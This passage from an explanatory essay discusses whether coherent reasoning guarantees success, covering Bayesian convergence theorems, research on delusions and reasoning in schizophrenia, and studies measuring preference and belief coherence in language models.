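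Poth and Dolega (2022) reply in *Bayesian Belief Protection* that a person can keep a conspiracy belief without breaking any rule of probability, because she can give up a less important belief instead. Suppose the woman is 99% sure of the conspiracy and, independently, 20% sure that a certain company's files would mention any conspiracy. Someone leaks the files, and they don't mention one. This rules out only the combination of a conspiracy and files that would mention it, to which she gave a credence of 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.198. The conspiracy is true in 0.792 of the remaining 0.802, so her credence in it falls only to 0.792/0.802, or 98.8%, while her credence that the files would mention a conspiracy falls from 20% to about 0.25%.

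Poth and Dolega are right on the narrow question of coherence. They suggest that if such a person is irrational, it is because her beliefs never settle into a stable and well-confirmed system, not because she updates them badly. But the calculation shows only that a coherent person could get stuck like this. It is much harder to establish whether actual conspiracy believers, or people with clinical delusions, are coherent. Levy (2024) notes that researchers struggle to tell Bayesian updating from motivated reasoning, because they can explain almost any conclusion by attributing suitable likelihoods to the person who drew it. This is much like inventing a utility function to fit whatever an agent does.

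### Do coherent agents find the truth in the end?

Defenders of coherence have a better reply, that coherent agents who start with open minds will converge on the truth if they keep learning. In an example from QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, two people watch repeated flips of a coin that has a 65% chance of landing heads. The sceptic begins with a credence of 1/9 in heads and the optimist with 8/9, but both give some credence to every range of possible biases. After n flips with k heads, the sceptic's credence in heads on the next flip is (k + 1)/(n + 9) and the optimist's is (k + 8)/(n + 9). After 100 flips with 65 heads, these are 61% and 67%. The gap is 7/(n + 9), so it keeps shrinking as n grows.

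This doesn't depend on the particular numbers. *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot 2013) cites a theorem that the statistician David Freedman proved in 1963 about repeated processes with a finite number of outcomes, such as coin flips or die rolls. According to the theorem, a Bayesian is practically certain to converge on the true chances if she starts with some credence in every range of values around them, however narrow.

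The best-known general result is David Blackwell and Lester Dubins's 1962 merging theorem. Nielsen and Stewart set out its conditions in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*. Two agents must update by Bayes' rule on the same growing body of evidence, which must eventually settle every question they have opinions about. The first agent must also give zero probability to every claim that the second gives zero probability, a condition called absolute continuity. The first agent will then give probability 1 to their opinions merging, which means that the largest difference between their credences in any claim will shrink towards zero.

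The theorem is about agreement, but it also applies to truth if we replace the first agent's probabilities with the real chances. If an agent gives some credence to everything that has a real chance of happening, its forecasts will almost certainly become as good as those of someone who knows the chances. So coherence, an open mind and unlimited evidence are together enough for accurate forecasts, but an agent can be coherent without having the other two.

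A coherent agent can rule out the truth from the start. If one person is certain that a coin lands heads 30% of the time and another is certain that it does so 75% of the time, no number of flips will change either opinion. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that absolute continuity is essentially necessary for one agent's opinions to merge with another's as evidence accumulates. Absolute continuity means that the first agent gives some probability to every event that the second does. Nielsen and Stewart deny that rationality requires this, partly because it is unclear whose credences an agent should match. An agent also cannot always keep every possibility open. If a dart could land on any point of a line, for example, there are too many points to give each a positive probability.

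The evidence must also distinguish between the possibilities. Belot imagines someone who flips a coin to find out which way it is biased and whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. The flips will reveal the bias but never the type of coin. Similarly, the woman with HIV gives a 1% credence to the truth, so she isn't closed-minded, but as she interprets them, trials can't distinguish a conspiracy from drugs that work.

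The promise of success is also less reassuring than it sounds, because its "probability 1" often comes from the agent's own credences. Belot shows that when a process has infinitely many possible outcomes, typical Bayesians fail to converge on most of the possible truths, yet each is certain she will succeed. He calls this a kind of arrogance that Bayesian theory makes compulsory. In *Bayesian humility*, Elga (2015) replies that Bayesians can doubt their eventual success if they reject countable additivity, a rule for adding up infinitely many probabilities. Rejecting the rule would make them more modest without improving their chances of finding the truth.

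The theorems describe what happens in the limit, and even agents that meet every condition may take too long to approach it. QuantEcon simulated 80 coins drawn from the sceptic's starting credences and measured the largest difference between the sceptic's and the optimist's credences in any claim about future flips. This difference still averaged 0.489 after 500 flips and 0.299 after 2,000.

In the meantime, evidence can even move coherent people's beliefs further apart. Nielsen and Stewart give an example, adapted here to an election. Ann is 10% sure that the challenger will win, and Bob is 90% sure. They consider a bet that pays out if the challenger wins and a fair coin lands heads, or if the challenger loses and the coin lands tails. Both give the bet a 50% chance of paying. Then they see the coin land heads, so Ann's credence that the bet will pay drops to 10% and Bob's rises to 90%.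 Both have updated correctly, but one of them is now much further from the truth about the bet than before.

Suppose the woman with HIV thinks a trial has an 89.1% chance of reporting success if there is a conspiracy, and a 90% chance if there isn't. The likelihood ratio is then 0.99, so every successful trial brings her closer to the truth. But she needs 458 of them before she thinks the drugs probably work, because 99 × 0.99ⁿ first drops below 1 when n = 458. If she reads the results of one successful trial a month, that takes 38 years. She would need another 38 to become 99% sure.

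### What else success needs

A coherent agent also needs accurate information, good hypotheses, skill, resources and feedback. The table shows how lacking any one of these could keep a fully coherent sailor from reaching a harbour.

| What she lacks | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Accurate information | Her chart shows the harbour two miles north of where it is. |
| Good hypotheses | She never considers that a current may be pushing her off course. |
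| Skill | She knows where to steer but can't control the boat in a strong wind. |
| Resources | She runs out of fuel before she gets there. |
| Feedback | Fog hides the coast, so she can't see that she is drifting. |

Better beliefs would help her with the chart and the current, but not much with the wind. These needs may be one reason consistency explained only a small part of the wealth differences between Dutch households.

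Good hypotheses matter because Bayes' rule only divides credence among the possibilities an agent already considers. Suppose a gambler thinks a coin lands heads either 30% or 75% of the time, and considers these equally likely. In fact the coin is fair. After 50 heads and 50 tails, the likelihood ratio in favour of 30% is (0.3 × 0.7)⁵⁰ / (0.75 × 0.25)⁵⁰, or about 289, so he is now 99.7% sure that the coin lands heads 30% of the time. He will pay almost 70 cents for a bet that pays $1 on tails, which is worth only 50 cents. More flips will make him even more confident, because 30% is the better of his two hypotheses.

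Feedback would help him if he paid attention to how much he was losing and asked whether both hypotheses could be wrong. The Dutch participants couldn't learn this way, because they didn't find out which account the computer had picked until they had made all 25 choices. An investor who was certain that it always picked the first account could keep her false belief to the end. Feedback can also come too late to help, since a patient who refuses treatment may find out that she was wrong only when she is dying.

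### Is coherence enough in the subjective sense?

The woman who refuses her drugs is instrumentally rational in the subjective sense, because refusing serves her goals given what she believes. The man who mistakes petrol for gin is also rational in this sense, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats his plan as coherent both locally and across all his attitudes. If an agent is fully coherent, so that its beliefs, goals, intentions and choices all fit together, that is enough, or very nearly enough, for subjective rationality.

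Weaker forms of coherence don't prevent an agent from failing by its own standards. The health-conscious man who smokes out of habit is locally coherent but still fails by his. The investor who always picks the first account has consistent preferences, but she fails by hers if she knows that both accounts are equally likely to pay.

Some philosophers think that what a person ought to do depends on the evidence available to her, not on what she believes. This standard falls between the subjective sense and the success sense, and a coherent agent can fail to meet it. If the woman with HIV had no good reason to be 99% sure of a conspiracy, she ought to take the drugs, even if refusing them fits her beliefs.

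## Are people with delusions coherent within a false frame?

The woman who coherently refuses her HIV drugs is imaginary, but some writers think people with delusions are real examples of the same problem. A delusion is a belief that someone keeps despite strong evidence against it, such as that her neighbours are poisoning her. Delusions often occur with hallucinations, disorganized thinking and a loss of motivation in schizophrenia, but they are usually the only major symptom of delusional disorder.

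The writer G. K. Chesterton gave the best-known version of the idea in *Orthodoxy* (1908), where he called the madman "the man who has lost everything except his reason". In one of his examples, a man thinks everyone is conspiring against him. If a friend points out that they all deny it, he can reply that conspirators would deny it too. On this view, the man reasons well within a false frame, meaning that the basic assumptions he uses to interpret new evidence are wrong.

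If Chesterton was right, people with delusions are good evidence that coherence isn't sufficient for success. But that holds only if their reasoning is coherent and their false beliefs are what keep them from their goals.

### Normal explanations of strange experiences

In the 1970s, the psychologist Brendan Maher similarly argued that people with delusions reason normally but have abnormal experiences to explain. Bell, Raihani and Wilkinson cite him in *Derationalizing Delusions* (2021) for the view that a problem with perception is enough to explain delusions.

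The standard example is the Capgras delusion, in which someone believes that an identical-looking impostor has replaced a person close to them. *Capgras Syndrome Triggered by Marital Separation* lists schizophrenia, dementia and brain injury among the conditions in which it occurs. *Distinguishing Reality* describes a theory that the delusion arises when damage disconnects face recognition from the emotional response to faces.

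Suppose a man who has had a stroke sees his wife and recognizes her face, but doesn't get the warm feeling that has always come with it. He concludes that she is an impostor, which would explain why she looks exactly like his wife but feels like a stranger. He then asks her what has happened to his wife and refuses to tell her his bank password. Both actions would be sensible if she were an impostor.

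An explanation can fit the facts and still be very improbable. Suppose the man initially thought there was a one-in-a-million chance that an impostor had replaced his wife, and thinks there is a 90% chance that an impostor would feel strange to him. By Bayes' rule, how confident he should now be that she is an impostor depends on how likely he thinks the same feeling would be with his real wife.

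| Chance of the strange feeling with his real wife | Credence that she is an impostor |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.009% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.09% |
| 1 in 1 million | 47% |
| 1 in 10 million | 90% |

A coherent man could therefore become convinced that his wife is an impostor, but only if he thought the feeling was almost impossible with his real wife. He might think so if he had never heard of brain damage that affects people's feelings about faces. But suppose a doctor tells him that strokes like his sometimes cause this feeling, and he believes her. He should then raise his estimate of the chance of having this feeling with his real wife to something like 1 in 100, and give up the idea of an impostor. If he believes the doctor and is still convinced, he isn't coherent. He could remain coherent by deciding that the doctor is lying, but he would then have to justify a second improbable belief.

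### Is there a second fault?

Max Coltheart's two-factor theory holds that a strange experience isn't enough to cause a delusion. According to the summary in *Aberrant Functional Connectivity Between Regions Involved in Belief Evaluation* (Panikratova, Abdullina and colleagues, 2024), one impairment suggests the delusional idea, and another prevents the person from rejecting it. The paper associates the failure to reject the idea with an area of the right frontal cortex and the neighbouring insula.

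The best evidence for the two-factor theory comes from people who seem to have lost the emotional response without forming the delusion. In 1995, Daniel Tranel and colleagues reported on patients with frontal brain damage who could recognize familiar faces but didn't sweat slightly more when they saw them, as people usually do. These patients didn't believe that impostors had replaced their families. Defenders of Maher's approach can reply that a change in sweating isn't a conscious experience, so the patients may never have had the strange feeling. *Conspiracy Beliefs and Monothematic Delusions* calls the two-factor approach probably the current orthodoxy, although Ema Sullivan-Bissett, who co-wrote it, has argued that a single factor should be the default explanation.

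*Understanding understanding in psychiatry* describes how the second fault might work. By default, people accept what their perception suggests, but they then reject it if it seems absurd given everything else they know. Someone who can't direct enough attention to this check keeps the absurd idea.

If this is what happens, the man with the Capgras delusion is locally coherent but not fully coherent. He validly concludes that he shouldn't give his password to a woman who isn't his wife. But he doesn't check the idea of an impostor against his other beliefs, such as that nobody has a reason to replace his wife and nobody could find someone identical to her. This may also explain why some people with the delusion make little effort to find the missing person. If the belief affected all their thinking, we would expect them to search.

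### Logic against common sense

Reasoning tests show more directly whether people with delusions have "lost everything except their reason". Cardella (2020), in *Rationality in Mental Disorders*, argues that people with schizophrenia or delusional disorder have lost common sense but kept their rationality, and are sometimes more logical than healthy people. Her most striking evidence is an experiment published in 2007 by Gareth Owen, John Cutting and Anthony David.

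They tested 17 people with schizophrenia and 19 healthy people with similar estimated IQs. Participants had to treat the first two statements of each argument as true and then judge the third. Eight arguments were valid but absurd. For example, if all buildings speak loudly and a hospital doesn't, then a hospital isn't a building. Another seven sounded right but were invalid. In one, the premises were "if the sun rises, it is in the east" and "the sun is in the east," and the conclusion was "the sun rises." This doesn't follow, because the first statement allows the sun to be in the east for some other reason.

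On average, the people with schizophrenia judged 8.76 of the 15 arguments correctly, compared with 6.21 for the healthy people. Their advantage was larger on the familiar-sounding arguments (0.82 standard deviations) than on the absurd ones (0.54), although Cardella attributes it to the absurd ones. The difference on the absurd arguments alone could easily have been due to chance.

Participants in the experiment could also have got full marks without following any of the arguments. The logical answer to every question was the opposite of the common-sense one, so they only had to call every absurd conclusion true and every familiar one false. Owen and his colleagues thought their patients were probably worse at common sense rather than better at logic.

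Revsbech and colleagues fixed this problem in a 2015 study in Copenhagen by adding arguments where logic and common sense agree. They tested 38 people with schizophrenia and 38 healthy people, and the patients scored lower on all four kinds of argument. The table compares the two studies on the kinds of argument that both used.

| Correct answers | London, schizophrenia | London, healthy | Copenhagen, schizophrenia | Copenhagen, healthy |
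|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid but absurd | 78% | 63% | 54% | 80% |
| Invalid but familiar | 36% | 17% | 29% | 36% |

The Copenhagen comparison was unfair to the patients because the healthy group consisted mainly of hospital staff and medical students, who scored higher on an intelligence test. After the researchers adjusted for intelligence and other mental abilities, the groups did not differ reliably on any kind of argument. The London participants read the problems aloud to a researcher, who might have given unintended hints, while the Copenhagen participants worked on paper without help. The London result is therefore weak evidence that schizophrenia makes people more logical, but neither study shows that it makes them much less logical than other people of similar ability.

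Earlier research also supports this. *Reasoning in schizophrenia* (Cardella and Gangemi) traces the opposite view to von Domarus, who suggested in 1944 that people with schizophrenia treat two things as identical if they share a property. A patient of the psychiatrist Silvano Arieti supposedly reasoned that she was the Virgin Mary because both were virgins. In later experiments, healthy people were just as likely to make this kind of mistake.

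In a 1997 study by Kemp and colleagues, people with current delusions, whose average IQ was 108, judged arguments as well as healthy people did. But they made more mistakes when reasoning about upsetting subjects, such as what a woman would do after being raped. This matters because many delusions are about frightening things.

Mellet and colleagues found a task on which people with schizophrenia did better than healthy people. They asked participants to arrange two shapes so as to break a rule: whenever the left-hand shape isn't a red square, the right-hand one must be a yellow circle. Most healthy people put a red square on the left and a yellow circle on the right, apparently because those shapes appear in the rule. This doesn't break the rule, which applies only when the left-hand shape isn't a red square. A blue square on the left and a green circle on the right would break it. The 26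 people with schizophrenia were less likely than the 26 healthy people to make this mistake. Mellet and colleagues think that the patients' difficulty in using context, which is usually a handicap, helped them here because the context was misleading.

This advantage doesn't appear in every test with tempting wrong answers. *Investigating the Specificity of Dual-Processing Deficits to Delusions* (Tzotzoli, Goozee and colleagues, 2026) compared 26 people with schizophrenia, 14 of whom had delusions, with 22 healthy people. On nine questions designed to mislead intuition, the patients averaged 3.50 correct answers and the healthy people 3.45. The patients did worse on a separate test of general reasoning, averaging 15.06 correct answers out of 25, compared with 18.18 for the healthy people. Patients with delusions didn't differ reliably from patients without them on either test, but the groups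 were too small to rule out a real difference.

Someone can therefore have a delusion without being generally bad at logic. Bell and colleagues add that most people with severe cognitive difficulties, for instance after a brain injury, never develop delusions. People with delusions can usually reason normally about other subjects.

### Jumping to conclusions

The most studied evidence against Chesterton's view comes from the beads task. A researcher shows a participant two jars, one with 60 black beads and 40 yellow, the other with 40 black and 60 yellow. She then hides the jars and draws beads one at a time from one of them until the participant is certain which jar it is. Cardella and Gangemi report that people with delusions typically ask for one or two beads and healthy people for three or four.

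Deciding early isn't incoherent in itself, and a second or third bead adds little accuracy. A participant who decides after one bead picks the right jar 60% of the time. With two beads she is still right 60% of the time, because she has to guess when their colours differ. With three she is right about 65% of the time. Someone who finds the task tedious may reasonably stop after one bead. Her attitudes conflict only if she knows what is in the jars and claims to be certain anyway.

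The difference is also smaller than early studies suggested. In the meta-analyses that Bell and colleagues cite, patients with current delusions took only 0.6 fewer beads than patients without them, and 40% to 50% of patients showed no sign of haste. A large study of people in their first episode of psychosis found that general cognitive difficulties entirely explained their haste. *Jumping to conclusions and delusional ideation* (2025) combined studies of people with and without psychosis, and concluded that either haste is unrelated to delusional ideas or researchers measure one of them badly. It didn't assess how severe people's delusions were, so haste might still matter in more serious cases.

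Difficulty giving up a belief is better evidence of incoherence. *Belief Revision and Delusions* describes an experiment by Steffen Moritz and Todd Woodward in which a picture of a mermaid appeared piece by piece. At first it could have been a fish, but later pieces made this implausible. People with schizophrenia lowered their ratings of how plausible the fish was less than healthy people and other psychiatric patients did. If they recognized the new pieces as parts of a woman, their ratings didn't fit what they could see.

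This problem may contribute to delusions. *Reasoning and interpretation cognitive biases related to psychotic characteristics*, a 2024 review of reviews, reports a medium-to-large link between inflexible belief and how firmly people hold their delusions. But some of the studies measured inflexibility by asking people about the delusion itself, which inflates the link. And when Tzotzoli and colleagues gave people hints that their answers might be wrong, those with delusions changed about as many answers as everyone else.

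### Which delusions fit the description?

Delusional disorder comes closest to Chesterton's description. *Delusional disorder and its differentiation from schizophrenia* (Rossi Grauenfels, Henriksen and Nordgaard, 2026) reviews classic accounts by six psychiatrists, who describe patients trying hard to make their delusions consistent with one another and with the ordinary world. One patient of Karl Jaspers was convinced his wife was unfaithful. He remembered someone had once called her a *Blumenarrangement*, German for "floral arrangement", and took it as a reference to an affair with a Mr Blum.

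Some of these belief systems are so well organized that the psychiatrist Mario Rossi Monti compared them to scientific theories. The patient may respond to objections by revising less important beliefs to protect a central belief that never changes. For example, if Jaspers's patient had learned that Mr Blum was abroad that summer, he might have decided that the affair began in the autumn.

Even this kind of delusion may not be fully coherent. Rossi Grauenfels and colleagues quote the psychiatrist Eugène Minkowski as saying that such patients exclude "the contingent and the fortuitous", so to them nothing can be a coincidence. But a husband hears thousands of remarks about his wife over the years, and a few are bound to resemble another man's name. If he accepts coincidences everywhere else, he has no good reason to rule one out here.

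Clear explanations can also make a delusion sound more logical than it is. Cardella cites a woman with delusional disorder who had killed her baby. The woman said that souls are judged by their actions, that her baby had performed none and so had no soul, and that the death therefore didn't matter. Neither conclusion follows, because a baby could have a soul that hasn't done anything yet, and a death could matter for other reasons.

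A better example is Stefanidis, a neuroscience student who wrote about his own psychosis. He believed that a neighbour had entered his locked room and put a tracking device in his abdomen. When doctors asked how the neighbour got in, he replied that the man had broken himself down into atoms and reassembled himself inside. This also explained why there was no scar. His explanation fitted his belief, the locked room and the missing scar, but it clashed with what a neuroscientist would know about bodies.

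Other delusions in schizophrenia don't seem to come from reasoning at all. Rossi Grauenfels and colleagues mention a patient who saw three marble tables in a café and was instantly certain that the world was about to end. *Poor insight and self-disorders in schizophrenia* explains that people experience such delusions as direct revelations and rarely look for evidence. Maher's theory fits these cases only if the abnormal experience is the sense of revelation itself. The person is then trusting an overwhelming feeling, which is hardly good reasoning.

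Many people with schizophrenia also seem to live in two frames at once, which the psychiatrist Eugen Bleuler called "double bookkeeping". *Double bookkeeping in schizophrenia spectrum disorder* (Stephensen, Urfer-Parnas and Parnas, 2023) describes a patient who believed that the CIA had surrounded his hospital to kill him, yet calmly went out to buy ice cream. Of the 25 patients interviewed for the study, nearly all with schizophrenia, 24 described living in two realities. Most could tell their psychotic experiences apart from everyday life, but often found them more real than the world they shared with others.

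If the man really believed that the CIA would shoot him outside and wanted to live, going out was locally incoherent. He may instead have kept his beliefs about the CIA separate from those that guided his errands, as Lewis did with his two maps of Princeton. Or the CIA may have belonged to a private reality that he didn't expect to meet on the way to the shop. On any of these readings, calling him coherent within a false frame is misleading, because he relied on a true frame to buy the ice cream.

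Rossi Grauenfels and colleagues examined 46 classic cases of delusional disorder and found double bookkeeping in only one. They suspect that a psychiatrist today would diagnose that patient with a condition related to schizophrenia. The psychiatrists who wrote up these cases were also defining the disorder, so they may have chosen patients who matched their definitions. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that Chesterton's description fits many people with delusional disorder and far fewer with schizophrenia.

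Keeping the two realities apart seems to help. Elyn Saks, a professor who has schizophrenia, compares her life to two trains on parallel tracks, one carrying her work and family and the other her frightening thoughts. Stephensen and colleagues' patients felt most at ease when they could keep the realities apart, and the two often collided when their psychosis became acute. The collision could be a result of worsening illness rather than its cause. But a person who can't get rid of a delusion is probably better off if it doesn't guide what she does, even though this makes her less coherent.

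Not everyone can keep their delusions separate from ordinary life. *Recent Work on the Nature and Development of Delusions* notes that people have left their jobs, moved to other cities and cut off their families because of delusions. According to *Double bookkeeping and schizophrenia spectrum*, the separation is clearest in stable patients, while people in acute psychosis may act on their experiences.

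### Why do delusions get in the way?

When a person with a delusion fails to reach a goal, the false belief may be only one of the reasons. Suppose a man believes his colleagues are poisoning his coffee. The table shows four ways he could lose his job.

| Problem | How he loses his job |
|---|---|
| False frame | He reports a colleague to the police for poisoning him. |
| Other symptoms | He hears voices and can't concentrate, or has no motivation to get up. |
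| Stigma | His manager learns of his diagnosis and dismisses him, although his work is good. |
| Loss of trust | He avoids the colleagues who could help him finish a project on time. |

A man who falsely believes he is being poisoned can act coherently by reporting or avoiding the person he suspects, since either would be a sensible way to stay alive if he were right. The belief also cuts him off from feedback, because the people who could correct it are those he trusts least. Cardella describes a similar case in which Henry, a man with schizophrenia, took strangers' coughs as a sign that they could hear his thoughts. He grew anxious around people and stayed at home for days, where he was unlikely to find out he was wrong.

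Symptoms other than delusions seem to cause much of the impairment in schizophrenia. Rossi Grauenfels and colleagues cite research in which people with delusional disorder held their delusions with more conviction than people with schizophrenia, but were less disorganized. When researchers compared patients of similar ages, schizophrenia was most clearly distinguished by poorer functioning and more "negative" symptoms, such as loss of motivation. So the group with firmer delusions had less trouble with everyday life.

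The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a diagnosis of delusional disorder requires that the person's life not be markedly impaired except by the effects of the delusion. The American diagnostic manual, DSM-5, also states that mental disorders usually involve significant distress or disability. People with strange beliefs who cope well are therefore less likely to see a psychiatrist, which makes such beliefs look more harmful than they are. Bell and colleagues report a similar bias in studies of mental ability, where people with psychosis differ much less from others in community surveys than in clinics.

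Some people with similar beliefs seem to manage well. In 1999, Emmanuelle Peters and colleagues found that Druids and Hare Krishnas reported about as many delusion-like ideas as hospital patients with delusions, and held them with similar conviction, but were much less distressed and preoccupied by them. Bell and colleagues mention another religious group whose members thought electromagnetic waves were attacking them and wrapped themselves in white cloth for protection. A psychiatrist might well diagnose a person who did this alone, but these people had friends who shared the belief and helped them cope.

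Bell and colleagues think that delusions involve a fault in the mental processes people use to form alliances and manage relationships. This would explain why so many delusions are about persecution, status or betrayal, and why they resist correction by friends. It would also help explain why a delusion harms a person's social life more than an equally improbable belief that she shares with her community. But shared false beliefs can also be dangerous. Members of one group who expected a spaceship to collect them killed themselves together, believing this would take them to a higher level of existence.

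### Can a delusion help?

The philosopher Lisa Bortolotti thinks some irrational beliefs help people pursue their goals. *In the Twisted Fairytale of Human Agency* (Bortolotti, 2025) begins with the mild overconfidence most people have about their abilities and future. Someone who overestimates her chances may keep going after a setback that would make a more realistic person give up.

Bortolotti extends the argument to delusions, which she regards as emergency responses. A person paralysed by anxiety can't pursue any goal, and a delusion may bring enough relief for them to act. For example, some people deny a disability after an illness or injury, a condition called anosognosia. Bortolotti describes a woman who can't move one arm but insists that she can clap. Such denial is associated with less anxiety and fewer negative emotions, but it can also lead people to refuse treatment they need.

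The woman's belief clashes with what she can see of her own arm. However, the neurologist V. S. Ramachandran suggests that she keeps her old beliefs about herself consistent by rejecting new evidence. This protects her from distress for a while, but it won't help her get dressed with one hand.

Bortolotti also suspects that stigma causes some of the harm that people attribute to delusions. An overconfident businessman may hold a belief as poorly supported as a delusion, but others are likely to admire his optimism and invest in his company. A person with a diagnosis may find that nobody takes her seriously, even on subjects unrelated to her delusion. Bortolotti is right that how false a belief is doesn't determine how much harm it does, but stigma can't explain all of the harm. A man who thinks that his wife is an impostor will damage his marriage even if nobody else knows.

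Her strongest example is the "insight paradox". Some people with schizophrenia become severely depressed or even suicidal when they realize that their beliefs were delusional, though one might expect them to feel better. They may feel ashamed of what they did, lose their self-esteem and see little hope of recovery. Depression could also make people more willing to accept that they are ill, so insight may not fully explain the link.

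Restoring someone's rationality doesn't guarantee better mental health. Suppose a woman stops believing she is a secret adviser to the government. She can now look for a real job, and she no longer quarrels with officials who ignore her letters. But she has lost the role that made her feel important, and must face the years she spent on it. Her beliefs are more accurate and coherent than before, but she may need a lot of support before she can act on them.

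## Do more capable AI systems become more coherent?

The effects of coherence are hard to isolate in people, because more coherent people also differ from others in health, schooling and income. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are computer programs that learn from huge amounts of text how to continue whatever text they receive. They are a useful test case because companies release many versions, from small and weak to large and strong. Researchers can ask all of them the same questions thousands of times and compare their coherence with their scores on standard tests of ability.

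Studies of AI models use "coherence" for at least three properties: transitive preferences, choices that fit stated beliefs, and errors that stay the same when a model repeats a task. Only the first two are coherence as philosophers and economists use the word. The best-known claim that stronger models are less coherent is based on the third.

### Transitive preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argued that coherent preferences emerge as models grow. They had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They counted a model as preferring an outcome if it usually picked it, whether or not it felt anything. They then measured how often preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. The largest models produced cycles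 in less than 1% of triples. Random choices would produce them in a quarter of triples, because two of the eight possible patterns of three choices are cycles.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found similar results for choices between investments. On their scale, where 1 means no cycles, scores ranged from 0.957 for a small model to 1.000 for OpenAI's strongest model. But adding an option changed how the models chose between the others, so an agent can avoid cycles and still be incoherent in other ways.

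A model asked about hypothetical options never gets the one it picks, so Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, each model picked one of two questions, mostly from Quora, and answered it. Models that scored higher on an index of ability produced fewer cycles in their choices (correlation −0.67).

Part of this trend may come from models that tend to pick whichever option they see first. If the order is random, a model that always picks the first one is in effect choosing at random, so it produces many cycles without having conflicting preferences. When Wang and colleagues left out the six models with the strongest bias, the correlation was still −0.60, but the correlation between the models' ranks was no longer statistically reliable. For a second set of tasks, drawn from real occupations, the filtered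 correlation was only −0.25.

Wang and colleagues trust the unfiltered figures more, because they consider choices that form a cycle incoherent whatever the cause. That standard is too strict if the model has no preference between the options. Someone who doesn't mind which of two jobs she does can take the first on the list and lose nothing. But the filter seems to remove some of the weakest models, and a narrower range of ability would weaken the correlation even if the trend were real.

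Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, set a harder test and found no such trend. They took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. For example, the versions might range from a drug that slightly relieves a disease to one that cures it. They then had models choose between each version and 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times per pair. If a model picks the weak drug over a new museum half the time, it should pick the cure over the museum at least as often. A model passed only if the rate at which it picked the versions never fell at any of the six steps from least to most attractive.

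On average, the models passed 59.5% of the time. The average covers 16 entries from ten models, because six were tested both with and without time to reason before answering. Among three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the middle one did best.

| | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

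Reasoning helped all three, but it lowered the pass rate of another model, GLM-4.5, from 79.5% to 70.7%.

A pass rate of 59.5% is better than it looks, because a model with an independent 92% chance of getting each step right would get all six right only 0.92⁶, or 61%, of the time. The test can also be too easy. A model that always picked the first option would pass every time, because each version comes first in half the trials, so the model would choose each one exactly half the time and its rate would never fall. Similarly, people who always split their points equally got perfect consistency scores.

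Even so, the failures reflect real conflicts. When the largest GPT-5.4 directly compared two versions of the same outcome without reasoning, it picked the more attractive one 99% of the time. It contradicted itself only when it compared those versions with something else, just as the students ranked two job offers differently in two tasks.

### What averaging can hide

Moral choices look much less orderly. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two wrongs was worse. The models answered without reasoning first. Each set of 21 choices compared violations of seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness and respect for authority. In 36 of 60 sets, the choices the model favoured fitted a single ranking of the seven principles. Only eight passed a stricter test, which required the model to follow the ranking with at least 90%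 probability on every pair.

This is far better than chance, since coin tosses would produce a complete ranking in about 0.24% of sets. But swapping which wrong came first changed the ranking, or whether there was one, in 26 of 30 cases.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers across all its sets, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, but it didn't match any of that model's separate sets. The next table uses made-up figures for three options to show how this can happen.

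| | Picks A over B | Picks B over C | Picks A over C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 90% | 90% | 40% | Cycle |
| Second set | 40% | 40% | 90% | Cycle |
| Average | 65% | 65% | 65% | A, then B, then C |

Mazeika and colleagues also averaged over the two orders in which each pair of options can be presented, which may have removed some cycles from their results. Averaging is reasonable if one wants to know which option a model tends to choose overall. But someone who asks a model for advice usually gets a single answer, and that answer may depend on which option she mentioned first.

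The two studies also count failures differently. Seven principles form 35 triples, and a single cycle among them makes a consistent ranking of all seven impossible. If each triple had an independent 1% chance of being a cycle, about 30% of the sets of seven would still contain at least one. Cycles can therefore be very rare among triples even if sets of seven often can't be ranked consistently.

### Choices that fit beliefs

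In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether models act on their beliefs consistently. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they asked 16 questions about the same unknown fact, some requesting a probability and others a decision. They then used some of a model's answers to infer its apparent degree of belief, a single number, and tried to predict its other answers from that number.

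For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time. They were much less accurate for weaker models.

Some of the questions posed the same decision in different words. Suppose a model thinks a patient has a 40% chance of kidney disease. Smolin and Wilder might tell it to order a test if the chance is above one third, tell it that missing a case is twice as bad as a needless test, or offer it a bet that wins two points if the patient is ill and loses one if not. All three versions break even at a one-third chance, because 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 × 1, so a risk-neutral model should say yes each time.

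Weaker models often demanded a higher probability before they would bet, a framing effect that had largely disappeared in the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder illustrate the difference with only three models, and a dislike of risk could explain some of the reluctance to bet. However, their predictions also carried over from one wording to another much better for the more capable of the nine models, which supports the same conclusion. The results concern the models' coherence, not their accuracy.

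In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested whether seven newer models follow a rule of probability. Suppose a model reads a newspaper's track record and gives a 70% chance that the newspaper is careful. It gives a particular report a 90% chance of being true if the newspaper is careful and 40% if it is careless. Its overall probability that the report is true should then be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75. Potash asked for each probability in a separate conversation, so the models couldn't see their earlier answers and adjust later ones to match.

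On average, answers from OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 were within 2 percentage points of what their other answers implied. Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 did worst, and was one of several models that kept contradicting themselves on particular items no matter how Potash worded the question. Longer reasoning did not guarantee coherence, since some of the less coherent models reasoned for about ten times as long as the two best.

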